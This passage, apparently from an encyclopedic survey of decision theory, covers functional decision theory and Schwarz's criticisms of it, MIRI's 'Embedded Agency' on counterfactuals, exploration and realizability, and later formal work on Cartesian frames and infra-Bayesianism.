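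The commenter also described the original UDT as a form of EDT in which the "action" is the fact that certain source code implements a certain policy. On this view, an agent conditions on that fact and needs no intervention. The commenter said that people at MIRI mostly preferred a causal version. Yudkowsky and Soares published one in 2017 as functional decision theory (FDT).

### The formula for functional decision theory

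Under FDT, the agent asks which output of her decision function would be best, instead of which physical act would be. Yudkowsky and Soares write the theory in the same form as CDT. Let x be the agent's observations, P her probabilities, G a graph of what depends on what, and V the value of the outcome. Then:

- CDT(P, G, x) is the action a that maximizes E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x).
- FDT(P, G, x) is the action a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

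E stands for expected value. Inside the do-operator, FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in the agent's model that stands for the result of this same calculation. As in TDT, she can set it without knowing its value.

The graph must show more than causal dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function when both compute it, as two working calculators do when they add the same numbers. They count causal dependence as a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down the number on a calculator would have written a different number if the calculator had shown a different one. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours do not subjunctively depend on each other, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

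Like TDT, FDT recommends both taking one box and smoking, because the forecast depends on the agent's decision function and the lesion does not. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction by noting that even a CDT agent would bind herself to take one box if the commitment took effect before the forecast, but would have no reason to bind herself not to smoke.

The second difference between the formulas is in how they use observations. A CDT agent conditions on what she sees, but an FDT agent uses it only to select which variable to set. The effect is clearest when both boxes are transparent. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and puts the million in its box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. EDT and CDT agents who see the million take both boxes. An FDT agent compares what would happen if her function returned each answer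 on the input "full":

| Output on seeing a full box | 99% of the time | 1% of the time | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Box full, she gets $1,000,000 | Box empty, she gets $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Both boxes | Box empty, she gets $1,000 | Box full, she gets $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

In this calculation, the agent takes both boxes whenever the million is missing. When she can see the million, she still leaves the $1,000 behind, because the calculation includes outcomes in which she would have seen an empty box.

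Yudkowsky and Soares list the papers on TDT and UDT among their forerunners without comparing the theories, but the formulas show how they are related. Like TDT, FDT uses a graph and intervenes on the output of a computation. But a TDT agent first conditions on what she knows, so she refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging once she has seen the coin. FDT's formula leaves the coin's odds at 50–50 and so recommends paying, as UDT does. UDT 1.1 selects a whole policy, while FDT's formula selects an action for one input at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer the policy version, and that as far as they can tell the difference matters only in problems with several agents. Dai's problem, in which two copies win only if they choose differently, is of this kind.

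The theories also differ in how the agent learns what her output affects. In UDT, Dai's mathematical intuition subroutine or Slepnev's proof search worked this out. FDT takes the graph as given. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody knows how to discover such a graph from observation and experiment, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. FDT therefore makes no progress on what was already the hardest step. Its main advance is that philosophers can compare it with CDT line by line.

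### What the causal theorist holds fixed

Suppose a CDT agent takes both boxes from a perfect predictor and finds only $1,000. He says that if he had taken one box, he would have left with nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares object that he has described a world in which a perfect predictor made a mistake. He imagines changing his physical act without changing the function that produces it. Yudkowsky had made the same criticism of Bob, the causal theorist in his 2010 paper.

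Yudkowsky and Soares use the same argument against dominance, the main reason for taking both boxes. Taking both is better in every state of the world only if the contents of the box stay the same when the agent's choice changes. CDT assumes this, so the dominance argument restates CDT's method and gives it no independent support. If the forecast changes along with the choice, taking one box is the dominant option. This is a better reply to two-boxers than pointing out that they end up poorer. But it also means that FDT can't claim dominance on neutral grounds, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares rely instead on how well each theory's followers do.

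They find a more damaging result in an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. In their version, Death predicts people perfectly and will come for the agent tomorrow wherever she is. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. She is doomed in either city, so she should stay and save the money. But a CDT agent who expects to stay thinks Death will be in Damascus and wants to flee. Once she expects to flee, she wants to stay. Under a procedure Joyce has defended, she settles on a 50.05% chance of staying, where both cities look equally good.

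She then chooses as if she had about an even chance of survival, although she knows that she has none. She would not pay $1 for a truly random coin that Death cannot predict, because she calculates that it is worth nothing extra, even though using it would raise her chance of survival from zero to one half.

Schwarz reviewed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) includes parts of his report and his reasons for rejecting the theory. He denies that CDT requires anyone to imagine an impossible act. He says that a causal theorist who considers taking one box imagines that her decision function returns "one box" and that she acts accordingly. Several versions of CDT do not use Pearl's graphs, and Schwarz thinks that even Pearl's version can do without impossible suppositions. He adds that most causal theorists would not accept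 that their theory goes wrong in cases like the one with Death and the coin.

Whether the intervention is impossible depends on how the predictor works. If she is right 99% of the time because she is good at reading faces, the agent could take one box and find it empty, which would be unusual but not contradictory. If she ran an exact copy of the agent, the causal theorist has to suppose that the same function returned "both boxes" yesterday and returns "one box" today on the same input. The charge of impossibility is therefore strong when the predictor uses a copy or perfect simulation of the agent, and weaker the less her method resembles rerunning the agent's own reasoning.

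Yudkowsky and Soares say that TDT and FDT both rely on hypothetical worlds that contain impossibilities, but that FDT's are more useful. A deterministic CDT agent can take only one action, just as an FDT agent's function can return only one result. Anyone who objects that FDT agents cannot control a function should therefore also object that deterministic CDT agents cannot control their acts.

Schwarz thinks the two suppositions are not equally hard to make sense of. The rule that a false premise implies anything, which misled Slepnev's agents, causes trouble here too. If FDT recommends one box, the rule makes it true that the opaque box would be empty if FDT recommended both, but also that the box would contain a million, or even a round square. Schwarz also points out that an agent who supposes a mathematical falsehood while remaining sure of the axioms that refute it no longer has coherent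 probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's theorem deriving expected utility from conditions on preferences applies to FDT as well as CDT, but the theorem assumes coherence.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though that supposition may be contradictory. This example shows that people can reason about mathematical statements whose truth they don't know, but it is less helpful for an FDT agent that is nearly certain what FDT recommends and still has to work out what would be different if FDT recommended something else.

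### Which function, and who else computes it

Schwarz describes a man who is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born. On Schwarz's reading, FDT therefore tells him to have children, while a CDT agent in his place would have a much better life.

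The formula can be read more narrowly, as setting the output for only one combination of beliefs, graph and observations. The father had different memories, so his decision was the output for a different combination, and the son could suppose a change in his own decision without changing his father's. Yudkowsky and Soares use this narrower reading for the smoking lesion problem. In their version, the lesion changes what the agent wants, so they use separate variables for the decisions she would make with and without it, and setting one does not affect the other.

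Some of their other examples need a broader reading. In one, ten FDT agents each decide whether to spend $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten do. In another, somebody who hates exercise goes to the gym this week because next week's decision will be much like today's. The voters don't share all their memories, and a person's observations change from week to week, so their decisions are outputs for different inputs. If these outputs depend on one another, the graph needs arrows between them. The theory has no rule that would draw such arrows between the voters but not from the son to his father.

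Schwarz raises a related question. Suppose FDT recommends one act in a first problem and a different act in a second. When an agent imagines that FDT had recommended something else in the first problem, can she hold its recommendation in the second fixed? If not, she may choose an act because of the benefits of choosing a quite different act in another problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered having the agent imagine that she uses a different decision function, so that she needn't suppose that her own function returns the wrong output. This resembles Schwarz's suggestion that she suppose she is a different kind of agent. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the predictor studied the function she actually has. To get the right answer in Newcomb's problem, she must also imagine that the predictor would have made a different forecast, which requires knowing how forecasts depend on her function.

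Their definition also assumes there is a fact about whether a physical system computes a given function. They don't say what makes it true that a brain or a set of notes computes one, and they set aside how an agent would find out. Calculators are easy cases because people built them to do arithmetic and agree on how to read the display.

### Whether doing well is the test

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the basis of how well agents do when they follow it. Much as Yudkowsky had done with decision-determined problems, they compare theories only on "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. They say they have found no such problem where FDT does worse than a rival.

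Yudkowsky and Soares have no precise definition of fairness, and they give one reason in a footnote. Suppose that someone punishes whoever makes the same choice as a copy of an FDT agent. An FDT agent always loses this game, while a CDT agent may win it. The punishment depends only on what people choose, yet it seems unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares think a CDT agent should be scored on the corresponding game with a copy of a CDT agent, but they have no general way to construct such games. Schwarz objects that their standard of fairness is tailored to FDT. He argues that causal theorists would not accept Newcomb's problem itself as fair, because the agent's payoff depends on the contents of a box that she cannot affect.

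Schwarz also questions what doing well means. If you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and will certainly never face a similar situation again, he says you should obviously pay. Under FDT, you should refuse if the blackmailer is a good enough predictor, because people who would refuse seldom receive demands. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. The blackmailer makes demands only of people she expects to pay, but she misjudges some who would refuse. An FDT agent refuses as long as this happens less than 0.1% of the time, even after receiving the blackmail letter and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

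Someone who has received the letter does far better by paying than by refusing, but before any letters are sent it is better to be the sort of person who refuses. Schwarz grants that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime should consider both facts. But the engineer could also build a CDT agent with different values. An agent who would rather ruin a blackmailer than submit to her will refuse to pay, and one who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate. Schwarz thinks this would be the better design in a world like ours. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he expects that problem almost never to arise.

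Readers of his post defended FDT. One wrote in January 2019 that if predictors are perfect, situations where FDT agents do worse cannot occur, and that if predictors are merely good, such situations are rarer than those where FDT agents do better. Schwarz replied that he had meant imperfect predictors throughout. He agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he preferred to compare the theories over a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. By that measure, he thought selfish CDT agents generally do better.

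Another defender argued on LessWrong that the recipient of a blackmail letter cannot assume she is real, since she might be the hypothetical person whose response the blackmailer is working out, and probably is if she refuses. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. The defender's argument is stronger if the blackmailer runs a conscious simulation of the recipient than if the blackmailer makes an educated guess. The argument also raises again the question of which physical processes an agent should count as herself.

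Schwarz did not think he could settle the matter by calling FDT's advice insane. He wrote of himself and his opponents that "neither of us can prove that their judgement is right from neutral premises".

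## The 2018 synthesis in "Embedded Agency"

Functional decision theory starts from a graph in which someone has already marked the agent's decision and everything that depends on it. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI asked how an agent inside the world could get such a graph. They released *Embedded Agency* in late 2018 as a series of hand-drawn posts and as plain text. It treats the criticism of AIXI and the puzzles about predicted choices as parts of one subject.

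People at MIRI used to call embedded agents "naturalized", in contrast to Cartesian agents such as AIXI. According to a LessWrong commenter, Garrabrant said that he did not understand what naturalized agency meant, and nobody had even a toy model that deserved to be called a naturalized AIXI. *Embedded Agency* informally surveys the obstacles to building such a model but doesn't provide one.

The text now online is a version Demski expanded in August 2020, with the changes listed in *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"*. Forced exploration and Newcomb-like problems, which had taken up a few sentences each, got full sections. Demski also gave a more general reason why an agent might know its own action. The 2018 text had mentioned special occasions, such as planning ahead, but Demski now pointed out that a clever enough agent with access to its source code can always deduce how it will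 behave in given circumstances. The central argument was already in the original version of *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), the part posted on LessWrong on 31 October 2018. A reader who attacked it before the revision quoted its sentences about functions, AIXI's channels and copies of the agent.

### A world that is not a function

Demski and Garrabrant compare two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into images, and he looks for the presses with the best results. He can also hold in his head every version of the game he might be playing. Emmy is a robot who lives in the world she is trying to improve. She has no controller, and the single action she will take is itself a fact about that world.

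Decision theorists and AI researchers usually define the best action as argmax f(a), the action a with the highest f(a), where f(a) is the value of what a leads to. AIXI has such a function because Hutter's formula feeds actions into every environment program from outside. Emmy, the embedded agent, has only her world, which contains her and produces a single history. That history doesn't determine f for the actions she doesn't take. To maximize f, she first has to divide the world into her action and the rest, which responds to that action.

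MIRI's 2014 research agenda treated AIXI and the twin prisoner's dilemma separately. Demski and Garrabrant instead begin their part on decision theory with AIXI and move directly to the dilemma. They imagine two copies of Emmy with the same code and the same experiences. Whether one copy should reason as though she controls both depends on where she draws the boundary around herself.

Earlier theories obtained the missing function in different ways, and the diagnosis fits the failure of each:

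| Method | Where f(a) comes from | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning (EDT) | The agent's own beliefs, P(o given a) | If she knows she won't do a, the formula divides zero by zero |
| Intervention (CDT) | A causal graph with the arrows into her act removed | A copy of her keeps its old choice when hers changes |
| AIXI | An input channel in every environment program | The formula assumes the division between agent and world that she needs to find |

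Demski and Garrabrant explain the first and last of these failures themselves. They don't discuss the do-operator, and one reader was surprised that they never cite Pearl. On copies, they refer readers to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose section on CDT's flaws is titled "Impossible Interventions". The three failures are not equally well established. Everyone agrees that zero divided by zero has no value, but a causal theorist thinks the copy's choice should stay as it is.

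### One agent-shaped piece or several

The revised text uses one image to connect the two kinds of puzzle. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent has to cut "a you-shaped piece" out of the world, so that the rest becomes a function of her action. In Newcomb's problem and others like it, the world contains several pieces of roughly that shape, such as a twin or the predictor's simulation, and she has to decide which of them to cut out together.

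In the comments on *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant gave an example that combines the two. A reader had proposed fixing the five-and-ten problem by having the agent always keep an infinitesimal chance of taking either bill. The agent would then look for a proof that its payoff is a certain linear function of p, its probability of taking the $10. Because neither choice is ever impossible, the agent can no longer prove nonsense from a false premise about itself.

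Garrabrant replied with an example in which two agents run the same code. Each chooses between the bills, and both get nothing unless their choices match. The agent can prove that they match, so its payoff is 5 + 5p. But it may also prove, by Löb's theorem, that its twin takes the $5. Its payoff is then 5 − 5p, because the choices wouldn't match if it took the $10. The proposal didn't say what to do with two conflicting functions, so Garrabrant assumed that the agent would take the $5 by default. Its twin then does the same, which makes the proof about the twin correct.

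The reader answered that the twin would also have an infinitesimal chance of deviating, which would block a proof that the two always match. That may save the proposal in this case. Garrabrant objected more broadly that the proposal relied on a separation between agent and environment that somebody had "snuck in". The spurious proof had only shifted from the agent's action to the twin's, which the safeguard did not cover.

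Nobody in the discussion had a general rule for agents that only partly resemble each other. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has complete "logical control" over exact copies of itself, and that this control falls off sharply as the copies become less similar. They ask how this would work but don't answer. Drescher had asked much the same question about TDT in 2010.

### Forced exploration

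An agent that wrongly believes the $10 bill is worthless could discover its mistake by taking the bill. Under epsilon-exploration, the agent takes each available action with some small probability, ε, even if it thinks another action is better. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary ones. One way to prevent such predictions is to have the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure which action it will take.

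Nesov's rule, under which an agent does whatever it proves it won't do, has a similar effect. The post *Musings on Exploration* describes proof-based agents as exploring implicitly and agents built on logical inductors as exploring explicitly.

In a discussion of *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, one commenter called exploration a hack and thought that an agent who hasn't finished thinking should already be uncertain enough about what it will do. Someone replied that nearly all algorithms for multi-armed bandits, problems in which a player chooses repeatedly among levers with unknown payoffs, explore so that they don't keep underrating a lever. But an agent facing a single decision, unlike a bandit player, has no later rounds in which to use what it learns.

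Exploring can also be dangerous, Garrabrant pointed out, because an agent cannot start over and will sometimes try something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. It could instead explore extremely rarely and simulate the worlds in which its random numbers came out differently. This works only if nothing in its environment responds to what it does in those other worlds, an assumption Garrabrant called "not very embedded".

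An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from harmless exploration. In the revised text, Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent who applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if she could get away with it. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not predict the theft, or may see no point in punishing a single anomaly, so the agent learns that stealing is worthwhile. But if she then steals habitually, the interviewer will see that she is untrustworthy.

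The same effect appears in a version of Newcomb's problem where an agent plays many rounds against a predictor who foresees its usual choice but not its random departures. While the agent usually takes one box, the predictor fills that box, so the agent gets $1,000,000 in most rounds and $1,001,000 on the rare occasions when it takes both. It concludes that taking both is better and changes its habit. The predictor then leaves the box empty. When the agent experiments with taking only that box, it gets nothing, so it keeps taking both for $1,000 a round. AIXI, by contrast, can learn to take one box in repeated play because its predictor foresees its experiments as well as its habits.

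Random exploration physically does what an intervention does in a causal graph, because the random source makes the act independent of whatever the predictor studied. Garrabrant told the reader who raised infinitesimals that he thought a true source of randomness lets an agent "implement CDT". Exploration should therefore work wherever CDT does. A two-boxer will think the agent in the repeated game has learned the truth about its boxes. But even a two-boxer would advise the security guard to become honest before the interview, because the guard's character at that point affects whether she gets the job.

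Garrabrant also described a game in which small experiments give a misleading trend. The agent and a predictor each choose heads or tails, and the agent wins if their choices match. The predictor can foresee the agent's probability of choosing heads, but not the choice itself. It chooses heads if that probability is below one half and tails otherwise. An agent that rarely chooses heads will win more often if it chooses heads slightly more often. But if it extends the trend and always chooses heads, the predictor will always choose tails and the agent will always lose.

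### The view from outside

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that people who invent decision problems can easily say what each act would lead to because they are outside the problem. Someone who describes the five-and-ten problem writes a program for the world and then puts an agent into it. If the agent does badly, she can try another. To do this, she must first divide the universe into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole, which they consider most of the work. An agent inside the world cannot observe what would have happened with a different agent in its place. They have a similar reservation about Orseau and Ring's theory, which rates an agent from the standpoint of a super-intelligent designer who chooses what to place in the world.

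Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals and agents simply invent them. But they don't think it removes the puzzle, because intelligent agents do something when they make decisions, and nobody can yet say what.

Rob Bensinger copied an exchange about this from MIRI's blog to LessWrong. A reader, Konstantin Surkov, had asked what part of human decision-making is hard to formalize, since people reason about their own actions and easily take the $10. Demski replied with the comparison to someone who thinks she would have to be blind to take the $5, and he added that comparison to the text in 2020. He thought a formal reasoner was especially likely to go wrong when it treats itself as a natural part of the world, without a programmer having supplied a division between the two.

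Demski told another reader that somebody had once seriously proposed an agent roughly like the faulty program in the five-and-ten problem. The same reader said that when he decides, he imagines each act and its result, and is "selectively blind" to the fact that he would never choose the worse one. Demski agreed that people do this, and said the problem is to formalize the blindness so that it reliably gives good results.

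A further comment suggests that people get some of their skill from the experience of others. Someone deciding whether to stay up all night to finish a report uses a simplified model of herself, built partly from such experience, so she knows without trying it that she shouldn't drive afterwards. An AI system with no similar systems to learn from would not start with that knowledge.

### What the agent has to construct

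The argument in *Embedded Agency* could support a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that the agent has to construct counterfactuals because the world doesn't supply them. The strong claim is that treating an act as an intervention is always an error.

Abe Dillon, the reader who attacked the original post, rejected even the weak claim. He argued that an agent, by definition, influences its environment. A processor has a definite number of pins, and a person has a definite number of motor neurons. In his view, an agent should work out how best to use whatever it directly controls, and shouldn't imagine that it controls its copies if it doesn't. Another commenter answered that nothing in physics marks matter as input or output, and that an agent that knows only its official channels will overlook damage to its hardware and information that leaks out by other routes.

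Dillon was right that an engineer can give a machine a function to maximize by labeling the pins. But then the engineer has constructed the counterfactuals, and only for the circumstances she foresaw. The number of pins also doesn't determine what else would be different if the machine set them differently, which is the dispute when someone has copied the machine. So the weak claim holds, provided that the designer may do some of the construction for the agent.

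The strong claim is false as stated. Removing the arrows into an agent's act does no harm if nothing else that matters depends on how the agent decides. An intervention also gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem once someone has located the action. Demski said in the comments that the problem is "already solved" if the agent can draw a Cartesian boundary and ignore what it knows about its own code. FDT also uses an intervention, but on a function's output rather than the physical act. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses causal models as a common framework for describing such theories.

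One could still make the narrower claim that it is a mistake to intervene on the physical act alone when something else in the world runs or models the same computation. The argument about functions doesn't prove this, because it shows only that an agent has to decide which parts of the world to vary together. A causal theorist has a definite answer, which is to vary her own act and its effects. Showing that this answer is wrong still requires the arguments about predicted choices that divided philosophers before anyone applied them to AIXI.

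Causal theorists can also deny that the difficulty is theirs. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that agents who know in advance what their choices will lead to pose no new problem for CDT. He attributes some of the supposed problems to theories of subjunctive supposition, which deal with what would be true if something else were. That still leaves the difficulty unsolved, and Demski and Garrabrant would agree that no one has a satisfactory theory of supposition.

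### Probabilities for one's own acts

An agent can't condition on an action a if she is certain she won't take it. Some philosophers, including Levi, deny that she can be certain of this while she is still choosing. They hold that a deliberating agent assigns no probabilities to her own options, a view summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction." One argument for it assumes that people's degrees of belief show in the bets they would accept. Someone who bets on her own action can make sure she wins by acting accordingly, so the odds she accepts don't measure any prior expectation. On this view, P(a) is missing rather than zero, and the agent can judge how likely an outcome is given a without dividing by P(a).

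Joyce takes the other side in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009). He discusses a case by Andy Egan in which an agent needs probabilities for her acts because those probabilities are evidence about what the acts would cause. You have a gun aimed at a bad king. Killing him is worth 10 to you, shooting and missing −10, and refraining 0. You have a 30% chance of having a brain lesion that would make you miss. People with the lesion shoot 70% of the time, and people without it shoot 10% of the time and never miss.

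At first, shooting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so a CDT agent prefers it. But 75% of those who shoot have the lesion, so as she becomes more inclined to shoot, she should become more worried about missing. Joyce thinks she should act only once her beliefs account for her own inclinations and have stopped changing. This happens when her probability of having the lesion reaches one half. Shooting and refraining then look equally good, and she may do either. While she deliberates, she doesn't give an option zero probability merely because it looks worse for the moment, so she can keep comparing both.

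Joyce finds two ways to reach this state. The agent ends with a 60% probability of shooting if she keeps fixed how strongly each act indicates the lesion, and 40% if she keeps fixed how strongly the lesion influences people's acts. He associates the first method with a libertarian view of free will and the second with a compatibilist one, on which her choice is partly an effect of the lesion. He leans towards the second but says he has no principled argument against the first. So even an agent who follows CDT has to decide how far to treat her own choice as part of the causal order.

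A reader of the 2018 post suggested that an agent could rely on prediction alone, by examining its algorithm and seeing that it takes the $10. Nesov replied that an algorithm can respond to a prediction of its own action, even by doing the opposite, so a prediction cannot replace a decision.

Refusing to predict one's own acts would prevent the division by zero, but it wouldn't solve the rest of the five-and-ten problem. The proof-searching agents assign no probabilities and still take the $5. Standard probability theory also gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what an agent knows, so an agent that knows its own code can have no opinion about its act only if it has no opinion about some of the facts that imply it. A rule for choosing those facts would be one more way of drawing a boundary around the agent. The reply is a useful proposal for how to construct counterfactuals,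 but it doesn't show that an agent can do without them. It also doesn't affect Newcomb's problem, since the predictor can assign probabilities to the agent's act whether or not the agent does.

Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, connects this philosophical debate with work on embedded agency. He sets two requirements for an agent who regards herself as part of nature. Her model of the world must cover all of her reasoning, including her reasoning about herself, and it must contain only things she thinks might be true. An agent who exempts her own acts from prediction seems to violate the first requirement. An FDT agent who is certain what her function returns but supposes that it returns something else seems to violate the second.

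Herrmann argues that Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the standard form of EDT, comes close to meeting both requirements. But Jeffrey's framework doesn't represent how the agent identifies her options, a gap similar to the one Demski and Garrabrant found in argmax. Herrmann proposes that an agent sees herself as controlling something when its probability tracks how desirable she finds it. His agents are ideal reasoners with no practical limits, so the limits of real agents aren't the only source of the puzzle about choosing from inside the world.

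### A game about keeping a secret

A predictor can affect an agent by choosing what to tell her as well as by forecasting what she does. If several predictions would each come true once she heard them, the predictor can pick the one it prefers. The honest researcher in Soares and Fallenstein's scandal example uses a similar method to get $100 million from an EDT program. But the agent can choose a pattern of responses to the possible messages that works to her advantage. To do so, she must consider what she would do if she had observed something else.

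Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability, p, that the card is high. A scoring rule gives him a reason to be honest, and Alice loses p² dollars, so she wants him to think the card is low. Bob cannot see her face from the next room, but he reasons well about how she behaves. The announcement of the 2020 changes doesn't list this game among the additions, so it probably dates from 2018.

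Suppose Alice will play only once and has a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high. If she always hides her card, he can only say one half.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a low card | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Always hide the card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

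Before the deal, Alice would like to commit to hiding her card. If she then sees that it is low and updates on this, she will show it, because she no longer counts what she would have lost with a high card. A UDT agent hides the low card and pays 25¢ to keep the card secret in the case where it is high. Hiding is better even when the two cards aren't equally likely. If the chance of a high card is h, always hiding costs h² dollars and showing low cards costs h dollars on average, and h² is smaller than h when h is between 0 and 1.

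Demski and Garrabrant treat the card game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, where an agent also pays in one case to do better in another. The card game makes paying seem less strange, because people often keep secrets and Bob needs no supernatural powers. But it doesn't settle the old disagreement, since a causal theorist can still tell Alice to show a low card once she has it.

### A prior that foresees every situation

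UDT tells an agent to do what its earlier self would have committed it to. According to Demski and Garrabrant, this makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. An agent with a Bayesian prior over all possible worlds can do this. An agent smaller than its world has to think of new possibilities as it goes along, so its earlier self didn't know enough to make all its decisions.

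A reader asked why the agent couldn't commit in general to following UDT and work out what UDT recommends when the time comes. Demski replied that the agent would still need a specific, written-down prior to evaluate its policies. A Bayesian prior has to list the possibilities more explicitly than a logical inductor does.

This problem also affects AIXI. Statisticians call a prior realizable if it gives some probability to the process that produces the observations, and game theorists say that such a prior has a grain of truth. Some guarantees hold even when the prior is not realizable. If an agent's prior gives a hypothesis a weight of 1/1,024, the agent gives any sequence of observations at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The agent's total logarithmic loss can therefore never be more than 10 bits worse than if it had trusted that hypothesis from the start.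 For this reason, AIXI's predictions do almost as well as those of any computable method, even if the world is not computable.

Without realizability, however, her beliefs may swing back and forth forever, her stated probabilities may not match how often things happen, and she may fail to identify what causes what. The guarantee about prediction covers only the observations she receives. To choose well, she must also be right about what would have followed the acts she rejected. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the known proofs that AIXI or a randomized variant acts well all assume realizability.

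Emmy can't adopt this assumption, because a complete model of her world would contain a complete model of her, which would be as large as she is. One reader objected that a fractal contains perfect copies of itself. Another pointed out that this requires an infinite set, while real computers have finite memory. Self-reference can also make an accurate model impossible at any size. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will read the map and build the road differently.

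"Embedded Agency" objects that AIXI gets its results by being much bigger than the environment it has to learn about. A machine that approximates AIXI does not thereby learn how to reason about a world bigger than itself. The objection is not that AIXI is impossible to run. The paper credits AIXI with explaining how an agent like Alexei works, and an idealized theory of Emmy would be welcome even if it were just as impractical.

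*Embedded Agency* supports Yudkowsky against Dai, who said in 2014 that UDT already solved the problem with AIXI. UDT lets an agent recognize its own computation inside a world-program, but the agent still needs a list of world-programs that includes one close enough to the truth.

Any Bayesian agent has this difficulty, but it is worse for UDT. An ordinary agent who thinks of a new hypothesis can add it to her beliefs, even though Bayesian updating doesn't determine how much weight to give it. A UDT agent has to work out what her earlier self would have wanted in a situation she couldn't then describe. She could adopt a policy of trusting her later judgement about anything unforeseen, but trusting it completely would bring back the updating that UDT was supposed to avoid. Demski and Garrabrant list a version of this among their open problems and call it logical updatelessness. The problem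 is how to combine UDT with uncertainty about logic, where an agent keeps discovering consequences she had not considered.

Demski kept working on the question of belief. MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced both the revised text and his essay on radical probabilism, an account of good reasoning without Bayesian updating. He notes in the essay that a Bayesian generally has to assume realizability to be sure that her beliefs will converge, whereas a radical probabilist demands convergence without that assumption.

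## Formal theories of decision without a fixed boundary, 2019–2026

Demski and Garrabrant described what an agent inside the world lacks but didn't propose a rule for how she should choose. Several researchers have since offered formal theories, which differ mainly in how they represent the agent's action mathematically. This difference largely determines what she does when she faces a predictor or a twin.

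### Many ways to divide one world

In 2020 Garrabrant began with the division between agent and environment. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a rule that assigns a world, written a · e, to each pair of an option a and an environment e. The same worlds can have many frames. In one frame the agent might be a whole chess team, and in another a single player whose teammates belong to the environment. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) gives operations for splitting an agent into subagents and for combining agents into a larger one.

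*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) describes a frame as a dualistic carving of the world in which the agent is still embedded. Its example has three actions, three environment states and nine worlds. Each action selects a row of three worlds, and the environment determines which of the three is actual. The agent can ensure a property if every world in some row has it, and prevent it if every world in some row lacks it. An agent that can do both controls the property.

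The usual payoff table for Newcomb's problem is a frame with two options and two environments, "full" and "empty". A frame must assign a world to every pair of option and environment, including one-boxing with an empty box. If the predictor never errs, and the only possible worlds are those where her forecast is right, no world matches that pair, so this frame cannot be constructed. A frame with two options and a single environment can be, and in it one-boxing leads to $1 million and two-boxing to $1,000. A causal decision theorist will reply that the missing worlds are possible even though they never occur.

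An operation called Assume, which removes some of the environments, makes the dominance argument precise. The two-boxer compares her options first assuming that the box is full, then assuming that it is empty. In the frame with a single environment, she has nothing to assume. Another operation, Commit, removes some of the agent's options. Committing to one box guarantees the million in the single-environment frame, but it appears worthless in the two-environment frame, where the box could still be empty.

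Garrabrant also defines an agent as observing a property S if, for any two of her options, she has a third that amounts to doing the first if S holds and the second if it doesn't. An agent can't both observe and control the same property, because she would then have the option "if S holds, do what makes it false, and otherwise do what makes it true", which is contradictory in every environment.

This result applies to the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor. In a frame whose options are her policies, the agent controls whether the box is full, so she doesn't observe it in Garrabrant's sense, even though she can see it. A CDT agent uses a frame in which she observes the contents and so can't control them. Cartesian frames formalize this disagreement, but they contain no probabilities or values and don't determine which frame she should use.

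### Planning for the worst case

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020, partly to help agents that are too small to have a complete hypothesis about their world. A hypothesis in their theory can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, it might specify that every even-numbered bit of a sequence is zero without assigning probabilities to the other bits, a kind of uncertainty economists call Knightian. The agent rates each policy by its expected payoff under the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy, and follows the policy with the highest rating.

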